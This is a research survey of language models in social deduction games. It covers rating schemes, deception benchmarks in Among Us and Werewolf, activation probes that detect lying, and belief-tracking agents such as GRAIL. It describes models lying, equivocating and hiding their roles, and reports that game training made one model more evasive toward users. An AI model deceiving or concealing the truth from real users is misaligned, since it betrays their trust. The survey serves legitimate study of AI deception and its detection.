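Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, proposed a rating that copies do not affect. The simplest version imagines two contestants who each choose a model to play for them and want to win. At equilibrium, a model's rating is

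rating(m) = u(m, x) − u(x, x)

where x is the equilibrium mixture of models and u is the average result of the first against the second. In the example, each contestant picks A, B and C a third of the time. When the copy of B arrives, the two versions share B's third, and A, B and C all keep a rating of zero. A fourth model that won 30% of its games against each of them would get −0.2, because it does 20 percentage points worse than the mixture.

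A game can have several equilibria, so the method also needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule picks the most evenly spread mixture, but counting every entry separately would bring back the original fault, since a model entered with nine copies of itself would get ten shares. Liu and colleagues therefore count identical entries as one when they measure evenness.

The method was developed for chatbot rankings in which one contestant chooses a question, two others answer it, and a judge compares the answers. In a simulation, developers repeatedly submitted whichever new model would get the highest rating. The models came to specialise in the skills tested most often when they were rated by Elo, but remained more varied under equilibrium ratings.

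The method can fail to separate the weaker models when one model dominates. GPT-5 lost only two games in Foaster's tournament, so in the simple version the equilibrium would consist of GPT-5 alone, and each of the other six models would be rated only on its ten games against GPT-5. At least four of them won none of those games and would tie for last place, whereas Elo would also count their games against each other.

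Werewolf joined Game Arena, a public contest platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, in February 2026. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) presents the game as a test of probabilistic reasoning, communication and teamwork. The leaderboard uses an equilibrium rating and also lists the average cost of a game. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places as of 22 January. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says both models could spot contradictions between players' claims and their votes, and used them to win over teammates.

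Google's models came first in a contest that Google helped to design. No judge could favour them, but the designers choose the prompts and the line-up. The ranking is also nearly a year old and predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### A test on a related game

Both of those newer models took part in a test of Blood on the Clocktower that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. The game resembles Werewolf, but the ranking may not hold for Werewolf. Every role has a special power or handicap, and players can receive false information under the rules. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good team has to execute the Demon by vote.

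Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which one model played the whole good team and another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That gap corresponds to a 92% win rate. About 386 games are enough to estimate a single win rate to within five percentage points, but Patel's were spread over many pairings.

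Samples stay small partly because games are expensive. Patel spent about $20,000 building and running the test, or roughly $50 a game. At that price, 385 games for each of Foaster's 21 pairs would cost about $400,000.

In one recorded game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5:

1. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil.
2. Alex, an evil teammate, was the Baron, whose power works even if the Baron is dead. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse Alex, adding "I'm expendable".
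3. Harper made the accusation, and the good players executed Alex.
4. The real Undertaker, a good player who can learn an executed player's role, announced that Alex had been the Baron and that Harper's information was therefore genuine.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and went on killing until evil won.

The good players made the mistake Ada would have made in the false-Seer example if she had assumed that a wolf never accuses his partner. Their mistake was harder to avoid because an honest player had confirmed the accusation. The accusation was true, but it did not prove that Harper was the Investigator.

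GPT-6 Astra may, however, have come first because of how it played the good side rather than how well it lied. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the test, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equal when they played evil. OpenAI's advantage came from the good side, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The summary also reports that GPT-6 Astra was 580 points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A gap of that size predicts a 97% win rate.

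Patel took the rise in ratings as a sign that models had become much better at coordinating, planning and staying coherent over a long game, but found that current models still have limits in long-horizon strategy and reasoning. Ratings don't measure these abilities separately, since a team can win more often by improving at any of them.

Clocktower Radio, an anonymous project that ranks models on the same game with eight players, publishes margins of error. In each match, two models play two games, switching sides for the second. According to Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026), both games have started from the same random setup since April, which removes some of the luck. The project also replaced Elo with a Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the results at once, so the order of the games no longer affects the ratings.

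The ratings still have wide margins of error. In one version of the leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 had 1,747 ± 105 points after 34 matches, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had 1,743 ± 101 after 26. Despite their nearly equal ratings, Kimi won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo won 88% and 58%.

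## Measuring deception in Among Us and Werewolf, from 2024

A high rating on the evil side doesn't show that a model's lies won its games. An impostor in Among Us can also win by killing quickly, or because the crew votes out innocent players unprompted. O'Gara had judged the killers in *Hoodwinked* by how often the others banished them, without testing what they said. Later researchers examined the statements themselves. Social deduction games suit this work because the game program records every role and event, so researchers can check, for example, whether a player who claims to have been in the reactor room was there.

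### False statements, misleading truths and honest mistakes

Players can deceive with true statements and make false ones by mistake. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes two statements from meetings in a game modelled on Among Us. An impostor building an alibi says that it passed through Security and that "Eve was alive there around tick 12" (a tick is one step of game time). A crewmate says "I saw Diana alive in Security at ticks 2–3". According to the game's log, Eve and Diana were both already dead. The statements are false in the same way, and only the speakers' roles suggest that the first was a lie and the second an honest mistake.

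*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a player who misleads with a true statement, saying "I finished my tasks quickly" but leaving out a killing nearby. In that study, Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games of Among Us, and Google's Gemini classified the deceptive statements. About 91% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal remarks, and only 2% were outright falsehoods, so counting only false statements would have missed nearly all of the deception.

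Deliberate vagueness is hard to distinguish from ignorance. One of the study's examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", which an honest crewmate could also say. Two people who labelled the same 50 statements agreed on only 73% of them. No kind of deception predicted which side would win.

### Among Us as text

*AMONGAGENTS* provided the text version of the game that several later studies adapted. At each time step, an agent reads:

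- the phase of the game and the time remaining;
- which room it is in and who else is there;
- how the rooms connect;
- what it has recently seen and done;
- its tasks and their locations.

The agent summarises what it remembers, writes a plan and picks one action from a list available to its role. Unlike in the video game, players can also speak to others in the same room between meetings. Each meeting has three rounds of discussion before the vote.

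GPT-3.5 played all five seats in 20 games with one impostor, and the crew won 65% of them. When the agents could no longer see their earlier plans, the crew won 30%, and almost half of the games ran out of time, which counts as a win for the impostor. GPT-4 classed over 40% of the impostors' speeches as deceptive, but few of the crewmates'. Some of that deception came from the prompts, which gave each agent a personality, such as "The Manipulator", who was told to build trust and frame other players.

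### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

In *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) removed the personalities and gave the models only the rules and their objective. They ran 2,054 games with 18 models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, with models assigned to seats at random.

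Every model has two Elo ratings, both starting at 1,500. Its Deception Elo changes only when it plays an impostor, and the formula uses the crewmates' average rating as the opponent's. Detection Elo works the same way for crewmates.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering had much higher deception ratings than the others, but about the same detection ratings. Newer models were also better impostors than older ones, but crewmates showed no such trend. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress in AI was improving models' ability to deceive more than their ability to detect deception.

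The ratings measure winning, however, and an impostor gets the same credit for a well-timed kill as for a convincing lie. Comparing the two ratings is also problematic because a model fills one of two impostor seats but only one of five crewmate seats, so a better model will usually change the result less when it plays as a crewmate. Detection ratings would then be closer together even if models differed as much at detecting lies as at telling them. In 400 more games with only two models, the large Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. This fits the researchers' conclusion, but two models are weak evidence for a general trend.

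Mirakhor (2026) built the AmongUs-X benchmark to test whether agents win by deceiving or by other means. It covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. Agents report what they believe at fixed points in each meeting, as they did when the Stanford researchers trained crewmates to speak usefully. These reports can show whether an impostor changed other players' beliefs or just killed fast enough to win.

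### Reading deception from a model's activations

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to detect deception from inside the model. To get labels, they had GPT-4o-mini read each step of the 400 two-model games, along with the player's role, memory and private reasoning, and score lying and deception separately from 1 to 10. Lying meant stating something factually wrong, while deception meant any action or statement, even a true one, intended to mislead. Few scores fell in the middle of the range, and the researchers converted the scores to yes-or-no labels after checking some by hand. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth to gain trust.

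The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. Phi-4 has 40 layers, and the probe uses the 5,120 numbers from layer 20. It multiplies each by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

p(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The researchers trained the probes on the last ten tokens of each example.

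The best evidence for the method is that a probe can work on the game without being trained on it. One training set consisted of factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and another came from earlier research on contrasting examples. The probe trained on the second set scored 0.94 at detecting lies in Among Us and 0.99 at detecting deception. A score of 0.99 means the probe ranks a random deceptive step above a random non-deceptive one 99% of the time. De Ruiter and Kachergis's classifier for human Mafia players scored 0.59 on the same measure, but it used only the players' words, whereas the probe uses the activations of a model that has just been told its own role.

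The probe may detect the impostor role rather than deception, because impostors do almost all the deceiving and the two labels nearly coincide. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that the method might work for such "uninteresting reasons". The probe also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a dataset that separates the two explanations. It sorts statements from Among Us meetings by the speaker's role and, independently, by whether the statement is false. Crewmates lie too rarely to supply enough examples, so the researchers had models replay 1,616 situations as crewmates with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. A probe that recognised only the role would miss these lies and wrongly flag truthful impostors. The dataset leaves out statements that are true but misleading, so it cannot test whether a probe detects them.

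The probes trained on dishonesty failed on one dataset, which pairs common misconceptions with correct answers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the model was not trying to deceive anyone in those examples, even where the text was false. When they gave Phi-4 the start of the false answer that crossed eyes get stuck, it completed the sentence with "tired and sore". If they are right, the probes respond to something closer to an intention to mislead than to falsehood.

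They also tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret. A feature associated with promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with a score of 0.97. But adjusting such features did not make impostors more honest. Small adjustments had no effect, and larger ones made the model incoherent.

### Werewolf players who label their own lies

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models deceive in Werewolf and, separately, how well the other players notice. The games use the same eight-player line-up as Werewolf Arena. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, a distortion, a misdirection or a fabrication. Every other player records whether it seemed deceptive and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

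The program keeps a running suspicion score for each pair of players. It updates the score by adding 70% of the latest suspicion rating to 30% of the previous score. If a villager's score for another player is 0.4 and the next statement is rated 0.9, the score rises to 0.75.

The wolves won 70 of 100 games, the village won 10, and 20 had no winner. Agarwal and colleagues report that wolves deceived in 31% of their turns. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was 52%. Average suspicion of the wolves rose from 52% to 62% during a game, while suspicion of the villagers stayed around 45%.

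A listener who made accusations at random would have been right about as often as the reported 71–73%, because 1,228 of the listeners' 1,711 judgements in the paper's counts (72%) concerned statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive. (The same counts imply that 77% of accusations were correct and that overall accuracy was 57%, both higher than the reported figures.) The suspicion scores ranked a deceptive statement above an honest one only 55% to 58% of the time.

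The 31% figure for how often wolves deceive is also doubtful. In the paper's breakdown by role, wolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) deceptive, and villagers labelled 71% of theirs deceptive. The breakdown covers 324 statements, at an average of 32.4 per game, so it seems to describe ten games instead of 100.

If villagers call most of their own statements deceptive, the label must include ordinary caution. Under these definitions, a Seer who holds back a result is deceiving by omission, although keeping quiet may be good play for the village. Listeners found Seers more suspicious before the Seers revealed what they knew (57%) than afterwards (49%). In Agarwal and colleagues' data, an average of 58% of listeners flagged an omission and 40% flagged a fabrication, although they write that listeners tend to miss omissions and catch fabrications.

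### Checking claims against the log

*QUACK* measures deception using the game's record instead of the speaker's own label. Five crewmates and an impostor move between ten rooms, and each agent receives a map, a picture of its surroundings and a written summary. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in all nine combinations of crew and impostor, with 30 games per combination.

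GPT-5.5 breaks every speech into claims, such as who was in which room and when. A program that doesn't use a language model then compares the claims with the log. A person who checked 200 claims agreed with the result for 199.

Crewmates have no reason to lie about where they were, but 15% of their checkable claims about locations and sightings were false. They based 45% of their accusations on something they had seen, 43% on someone else's earlier accusation in the same meeting, and 11.5% on neither. GPT-5.5 won most often as the crew, in 81% of games, but its claims about locations and sightings were false more often than Claude's (16.4% compared with 11.5%).

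A false claim is weak evidence that the speaker is the impostor. When GPT-5.5 played the crew against Claude, 82.6% of the crew's checkable claims were true, compared with 76.4% of the impostor's. At these rates, a crewmate who suspects the other five players equally and catches one in a false claim should raise their suspicion of that player only from 20% to about 25%. The averages over all 270 games are harder to compare because they seem to count games with no checkable claims as zero.

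Yuan and colleagues describe the impostors' lies as crude. About 22% of the impostors' checkable claims were false, and almost none of the false claims were close to the truth, such as saying "I was there the whole time" after a brief visit. But the program counts misleading but true statements as true, and the prompt advised impostors to mix real information with "strategically omitted details", so the figures may not include their subtler deception.

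The exact rates also depend on which model extracts the claims. Yuan and colleagues repeated the extraction with Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 games in which GPT-5.5 controlled every player. The crew's rate of false location and sighting claims rose from 12% to 21%, and the impostors' rate of false claims rose from 21% to 30%. Removing the pictures from the agents' input had less effect. The agents planned their movements slightly less efficiently but still made the same kinds of error in meetings.

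### Deceiving by movement

Impostors can also mislead without speaking, for example by standing at a task they cannot do. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this by recreating Among Us in Minecraft, a three-dimensional building game. Six crewmates and two impostors see the world through their characters' eyes and write short programs to walk, attack or carry out tasks.

Two of the researchers went through 48 games and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 physical and 12 verbal. The physical ones include stalking a victim, killing only when nobody is watching and reporting the body of one's own victim. The verbal ones include inventing an alibi and claiming to have seen something that never happened. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then labelled the larger experiments. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human labels, compared with 0.80 between two people's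 labels.

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini or Qwen3.6-27B played each of 192 games, with different kinds of memory, planning and prompts. Impostor wins correlated most strongly with unwitnessed kills (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). The strongest correlation for any verbal act was 0.21. Ahn and colleagues concluded that physical deception contributed more to winning than speech.

Part of this pattern has simpler explanations. Impostors win by killing, so those who kill more often will also have more unwitnessed kills and more escapes. The crews also hardly ever used meetings well. Of their 105 wins, 98 came from finishing their tasks and only seven from voting out both impostors. Impostors therefore faced little danger from the vote and had less to gain from a good alibi.

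In the second experiment, 12 models played 1,152 games, with each model playing the impostors against every model's crew, including its own. Gemini 3 Flash was the best impostor, winning 70.8% of its games. The researchers labelled the games of the three best and three worst impostors, and found that the best pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game and the worst 1.9 times. But in the first experiment, pretending to do tasks barely correlated with winning (−0.07), and six models are too few to show whether it helps. Kimi K2.5 came second with 66.7% and relied more on false statements than the two Gemini models in the top three.

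Models that won more as impostors also tended to win more as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found a different pattern, perhaps because each model in Minecraft controlled a whole side. The correlation doesn't show that models that lie well also detect lies well, since these crews won mainly by doing their tasks.

Impostors killed nobody in ten games when they had only their first-person view. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave every agent in the main experiments a written record of the map and each player's last known position, so the agents depended less on sight than the setting suggests.

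### Lying within the rules

All of these studies face the objection that an impostor who lies is doing what the game requires. People don't consider someone dishonest for bluffing well at Werewolf, and a model that hides its role may be no less honest when someone asks it for medical advice. On this view, the games measure how well a model follows the rules and reveal little about whether it would deceive a user.

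Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that winning Among Us requires deception, but argue that the game is a reasonable proxy for situations where deceiving someone would help an agent reach its goal. In a post on the forum LessWrong, they add that their prompts explain the rules and objectives without telling the model to lie. On their conference poster, they argue that most other tests are more artificial because they force a persona or situation on the model, or study text that it did not produce.

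In the Minecraft experiments, some impostors received deception tactics with worked examples, and others received only the rules and their role. Those with only the rules stalked victims and avoided witnesses more often than those given tactics, so they did not need instructions to deceive. But the rules still made deception the way to win, and the models had probably learned that in training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think it likely that models' training data included text about Among Us. *QUACK* is more open to the objection that models deceive because they are told to, since its prompt instructs impostors to build a cover story.

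A stronger reply would be evidence that deception in the game resembles deception elsewhere. The probes offer some, because those trained outside the game worked inside it, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that probes trained on the game also worked in other settings. However, much of the outside data came from models told to pretend to be dishonest, which is also role-play. The result suggests that two kinds of permitted deception look alike inside Phi-4, but it leaves open whether a lie that nobody had asked for would look the same.

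The November 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon and Fujitsu gives more direct evidence that training on these games can change behaviour outside them. Reinforcement learning on social games made a model less likely to tell outright falsehoods as an assistant, but more likely to conceal or dodge the truth. The study does not establish that a model which lies readily in an ordinary game, without such training, will also lie to its users.

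Testing that would mean measuring the same models in both settings and comparing their rankings. Ahn and colleagues leave transfer to future work and call what they measured "game-bounded behavioral deception". Cui and colleagues warn against using their Werewolf findings to judge whether a person is lying.

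## Language models that keep explicit probabilities over roles, from 2025

Researchers can check a player's claims against the game's log, but the other players have to judge them while the roles are still secret. This requires reasoning about probability as well as language. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* gives an example that some reasoning models got wrong in 2025. Five people play Avalon, and two of them are evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, and so do Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve, who went on neither mission, is certainly good. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 missed this. One answer printed in the paper gave each player a 50% chance of being evil, so the probabilities added up to 2.5 evil players instead of two.

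Researchers, most of them at Purdue University, built GRAIL, an agent that uses a language model to read and write the chat and a separate probabilistic model to track who is likely to be evil. A fixed rule turns the probabilities into votes and team proposals. DeepRole also kept explicit probabilities over roles, but it did not use the chat.

GRAIL plays six-player Avalon with four good players, two evil ones and no Merlin or other special roles. The missions take two, three, four, three and four players.

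### From the record and the chat to a belief

The probabilistic model is a factor graph, a network that connects unknown quantities to the rules and evidence that bear on them. The unknowns are the players' roles. The evidence is the team that went on each mission, who approved it and whether it succeeded. Two kinds of factor connect them:

- **The number of evil players.** This factor gives zero weight to any assignment that does not have exactly two evil players.
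- **Each player's record.** A small neural network estimates how likely a player is to be evil, given the missions so far. The researchers trained it on about 104,000 human games without their chat, though 2,500 to 5,000 games would have worked almost as well.

Only the first factor is a hard constraint. A failed mission raises the probability the network gives to its members being evil, but unlike DeepRole's deduction step, the graph does not require at least one of them to be evil. The graph also leaves out rejected teams and the number of fail cards.

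The chat enters as a prior, a starting probability for each role. The language model reads the messages and says whether its suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. It gives only a direction, because language models often handle numbers badly. The program then sets the prior probability that the player is evil to

0.5 + β for a rise, 0.5 − β for a fall, and 0.5 for no change

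The researchers keep β close to zero in the early rounds and raise it later. They use lower values for smaller models, which judge the chat less reliably.

An algorithm called max-product belief propagation combines everything by passing messages between the parts of the graph. For each player, it compares the most likely assignment in which that player is evil with the most likely one in which the player is good:

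belief = W(evil) / (W(evil) + W(good))

Here W is the weight of the best assignment of each kind.

In an invented example, the agent faces Rosa, Sam, Tess, Uri and Vera, and the network estimates their chances of being evil at 60%, 50%, 33%, 33% and 20%. As odds, these are 3/2, 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The weight of a pair is the product of its members' odds, so Rosa and Sam are the likeliest evil pair, with a weight of 1.5. The likeliest pair without Sam is Rosa with Tess or Uri, at 0.75. The belief that Sam is evil is 1.5 divided by the sum of these two weights, 2.25, or 67%. For Tess, the likeliest pair that includes her has a weight of 0.75 and the likeliest without her has 1.5, so the belief that she is evil is 0.75/2.25, or 33%.

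Now suppose the language model rates Tess's messages as suspicious and Sam's as reassuring, and β is 0.1. If the priors multiply the odds, as in Bayes' rule, Tess's odds rise by a factor of 3/2 and Sam's fall by a factor of 2/3. Rosa and Tess become the most likely pair, at 1.125, ahead of Rosa and Sam at 1. The agent's belief about Tess rises to 53% and its belief about Sam falls to 47%, which reverses its opinion of both.

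### One round of Avalon

1. The leader proposes a team and defends it. When GRAIL leads, it picks the players it considers most likely to be good, or a random team in the first round.
2. The players speak in turn. GRAIL's language model receives the current beliefs, the round's chat and the earlier missions. Its instructions are to write a short, casual message, to sound unsure when a belief is near 50%, and never to mention the figures.
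3. The leader keeps or changes the team, and everyone votes. GRAIL approves a team only if every member's belief is below 50%, except that it always approves the first team.
4. If the team goes, GRAIL hands in success whenever it is a member.
5. The language model marks each player's suspicion up, down or unchanged, and the graph combines these marks with the updated record. The new beliefs go into later prompts.

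The language model can argue for a team, but it cannot cast a vote that contradicts the graph.

### Results against other agents

The researchers ran 20 games for each pairing of a good team with an evil team. GRAIL and Recursive Contemplation, which drafts and revises speeches, both used GPT-4.1. The table shows how many games the good team won.

| Good team | Against random players | Against Recursive Contemplation | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini | Total out of 80 |
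|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 19 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 57 |
| Recursive Contemplation | 16 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

GRAIL's lead over the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 is three games, far too few to show that it plays better. But it wrote only about 4,000 tokens per game, compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

A 75% win rate also depends on weak opponents. Carminati and colleagues' exact solution of six-player Avalon without special characters shows that the good team can expect to win at most one-third of games against a perfect evil side.

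The good side won more often as copies of GRAIL replaced its four Recursive Contemplation players. Its average win rate against two kinds of evil team rose from 20% with no copies to 23% with one, 43% with two, 65% with three and 68% with four. A single copy helped little because its teammates kept approving bad proposals.

The researchers switched off one part of the agent at a time to see what it contributed, using three sizes of Llama 3.1 and 40 games per version. The complete agent did best. Without the graph, the win rate dropped sharply as the language model got smaller. Without the chat prior, the agent still won 75% of games with the smallest model, so the record of votes and missions was enough to beat these opponents most of the time.

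The beliefs also seem to have made the agent's messages more accurate. When GRAIL used the largest Llama model, 9% of its messages contained an invented or false game event, compared with 20% of DeepSeek-R1's. The two agents used different language models, so the graph may not account for the whole difference.

### Games with people

The researchers then recruited 44 students to play in groups of three. In each group, two students were evil, and the third was good and had three AI teammates. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, in random order. To hide the AI players, the researchers ran two groups at once, with all six people in the same room, and delayed the agents' messages as if someone were typing.

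The good side won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with o4-mini. The difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.054). DeepSeek-R1 would have been a harder comparison, given its results against other agents, but its online service was too slow and unreliable to use.

After each game, the participants rated the good players from 1 to 5 without knowing that some were programs. The evil players rated the helpfulness of GRAIL's comments 3.88 on average, the human good player's 3.57 and o4-mini's 2.95. The good players gave GRAIL 3.69 and o4-mini 3.40. The paper reports that GRAIL's lead over people on helpful comments was significant, but the gap in the evil players' ratings is only about 1.3 standard errors. GRAIL's lead over people on contributing to the team's success was not significant.

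GRAIL was less certain about roles when people played the evil side than when language models did, and the chat changed its beliefs more. The researchers took this to mean that people are better at deceiving. People may also have found the agents easy to spot, since several copies of GRAIL on one team tended to repeat one another.

### One side of one game

All of these results are for the good side. GRAIL estimates the other players' roles, but not what they believe about GRAIL. Merlin and the evil players need to estimate those beliefs to stay hidden. DeepRole could play both sides because it calculated how its own moves would look to the other players.

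The structure also fits only one game. The network is built for six seats and Avalon's sequence of missions, and the voting rule is designed for a good agent. A version for Werewolf would need new variables, new records to learn from and a new rule for acting.

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, designed a solver that covers both Avalon and Mafia without any training. A language model translates each event or remark into a constraint from a catalogue written for the game. Facts, such as the number of fail cards, eliminate role assignments. Players' claims and hints only change the score of those that remain:

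S(a) = w^k × (1 + H)

Here k is the number of direct claims, such as "I am Percival", that would be true under assignment a, and w is a large number. H adds a small weight for each weaker hint that fits, such as a vote against a suspect. Dividing each score by the total converts it to a probability.

The researchers tested the solver on records of human games rather than in live play. In Avalon games where good players told the truth about their roles, it gave each player's true role an average probability of 60% from an ordinary good player's perspective. Guessing would give 33%, while GPT-4o mini gave 13% and the larger GPT-4.1 gave 15%. The solver added much less in Mafia, which has a less detailed public record. It reached 74% there from a bystander's perspective, compared with 69% for guessing.

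Giving a language model the solver's answers did not make it use them. From the perspective of an ordinary good player in Avalon, GPT-4o mini scored 12% with the solver's answers and 13% without them. Mafia players already know everyone's side, but from their perspective the model gave the true roles an average probability of only 89%, even with the solver's perfect answer in its prompt.

### Revac and CaM-Wolf

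In *Revac*, Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026) left the probabilities to the language model and gave it a better memory. One stage reviews the game and estimates everyone's role, another chooses a tone, such as aggressive or confused, and another writes the speech or vote. Between turns, the agent updates a profile of each player and a graph of who has accused, defended or voted against whom. In one game, two players claimed to be the Detective and two claimed to be the Doctor. One supposed Doctor's story protected one supposed Detective, and from this Revac correctly inferred that both were mafia.

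Revac won the unrestricted division of the MINDGAMES competition. It is probably the entry the organisers list as Phoebus, since the ratings match. Its rating was about six points above the runner-up's 7.8. Blunders decided many of the games, so the ranking is weak evidence of which part of Revac mattered.

The team's own test has only 13 situations. Adding the memory raised role-guessing accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points with each of the three language models tried. Also letting the agent choose its tone then raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 74% to 89%. But the agent chooses its tone after guessing the roles, so this gain is probably due to chance, and the smaller gains from memory could be too.

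*CaM-Wolf* has a language model list observations from the game, a deduction and a conclusion for each player whose role it infers, without keeping probabilities. Training rewards correct conclusions and tests whether the cited evidence matters. A program deletes a cited observation from the log and has a language model infer the role again. If the conclusion stays the same, the agent loses reward for citing irrelevant evidence. It also loses reward if deleting an observation it did not cite changes the conclusion. A smaller model seems to make these second inferences, so the test may show what evidence that model needs rather than what the agent relied on.

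In seven-player Werewolf, CaM-Wolf won 52% of 50 games as the village against a prompted agent built on the same language model. In the same role, a copy of that agent won 24%, and the best of the other methods won 34%. Against GPT-4o, CaM-Wolf won 60 of 100 games, counting both sides. Without the reward for faithful evidence it won 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

CaM-Wolf can also play by video. One model transcribes people's speech and describes their gestures and expressions, and an animated face delivers the agent's replies. Sixteen volunteers played five games each with a mixture of agents. CaM-Wolf won 46.8% of its games and the volunteers won 45.2% of theirs. Volunteers preferred video to text, but nobody measured whether seeing faces helped the agent find wolves, because the games between agents used only text and every agent in the games with people had the same video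 system.

### Whether beliefs drive the moves

GRAIL's votes follow its beliefs because a rule makes them. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, studied a looser design, in which a language model sees the beliefs and makes its own decisions. They ran 1,080 nine-player games of Werewolf with a DeepSeek chat model in every seat. A program revised each player's beliefs after every relevant event:

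logit(new belief) = logit(old belief) + w × d × c

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The weight w measures how strong this kind of evidence is, d gives its direction, and c measures how credible the observer finds its source. An accusation with a weight of 1.1 from a fully trusted player raises suspicion from 25% to 50%. If c is 0.2, suspicion rises only to 29%. The researchers set these values by hand, so the result only approximates Bayes' rule.

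When every player saw their beliefs, the village won 39.0% of 200 games, compared with 20.5% when nobody did. The top suspect was a wolf 68.6% of the time, but this figure includes the beliefs of wolves, who know their partners. When only good players saw beliefs, the top suspect was a wolf 49.3% of the time, compared with roughly 37.5% for guessing. In those beliefs, the average probability of being a wolf was only four percentage points higher for wolves than for innocent players.

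Players targeted their top suspect in only 21% of relevant decisions. That figure includes wolves, whose top suspect is usually their own partner. In games where only good players saw beliefs, the figure was 37%. An agent might still use a belief in other ways, for example by speaking more cautiously.

The village won 25.3% of games when only good players saw beliefs and 31.3% when only wolves did. If better information had caused the improvement, the village should have won more often when only good players saw beliefs. The gap is only 1.2 standard errors, so the order may be chance. However, the village's gain of about five points when only good players saw beliefs, compared with when no one did, could be chance too. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. The extra text may have changed how the wolves played.

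The witch, who can poison one player, became more careful. Wrong poisonings fell from 22 to 4 in 200 games, while correct ones stayed at 7. Telling agents more firmly to follow their beliefs did not help. They chose the top suspect slightly more often, 28% of the time instead of 25%, but the village won 36% of 80 games instead of 41%.

Researchers could settle whether the probabilities matter by comparing the results with those from shuffled beliefs and from a prompt written without a section for beliefs. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* asks models for their beliefs only after the games are over, so the questions can't affect play.

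### What stronger models change

Newer models need less help calculating updated probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave language models a prior, some evidence and the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis. The models updated their beliefs badly when they answered without reasoning first. When they did reason, recent open models came close to the exact answer on simpler problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled harder ones by writing and running code. The researchers concluded that strict external systems for updating beliefs may no longer be necessary.

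The models struggled with the probabilities that Avalon players have to guess, such as how often an evil player approves an all-good team. GRAIL's network learned these from human games, and skill at arithmetic is no substitute for knowing them. But a strong general model may already estimate them well. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched GRAIL in 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since done well on the *AVCORP* test without a separate solver. GRAIL's published comparisons include no model released after 2025, so its advantage in play over newer models is unknown, though probably smaller than in those comparisons.

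The case for a lightweight, visible record of beliefs is stronger. When Filbry and colleagues asked language models about related events in separate conversations, most models gave contradictory probabilities in more than half of the tests. The researchers recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs to stay consistent and to let people inspect it.

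## Whether winning shows social reasoning

Many researchers use social deduction games to test for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, but a team can win for other reasons. An agent called GRAIL won most of its games against other agents without working out what any of the other players believed about it.

A player can win for reasons other than good social reasoning. The rules may favour one side, such as the wolves in an eight-player game without special roles. Opponents may blunder, as players did in half of the Secret Mafia games in the MINDGAMES competition. Copies of one model may recognise each other by their style, as the finalists in Werewolf Arena seemed to do. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a poor player can win because of strong teammates, and that a wolf can survive by repeating what the villagers say.

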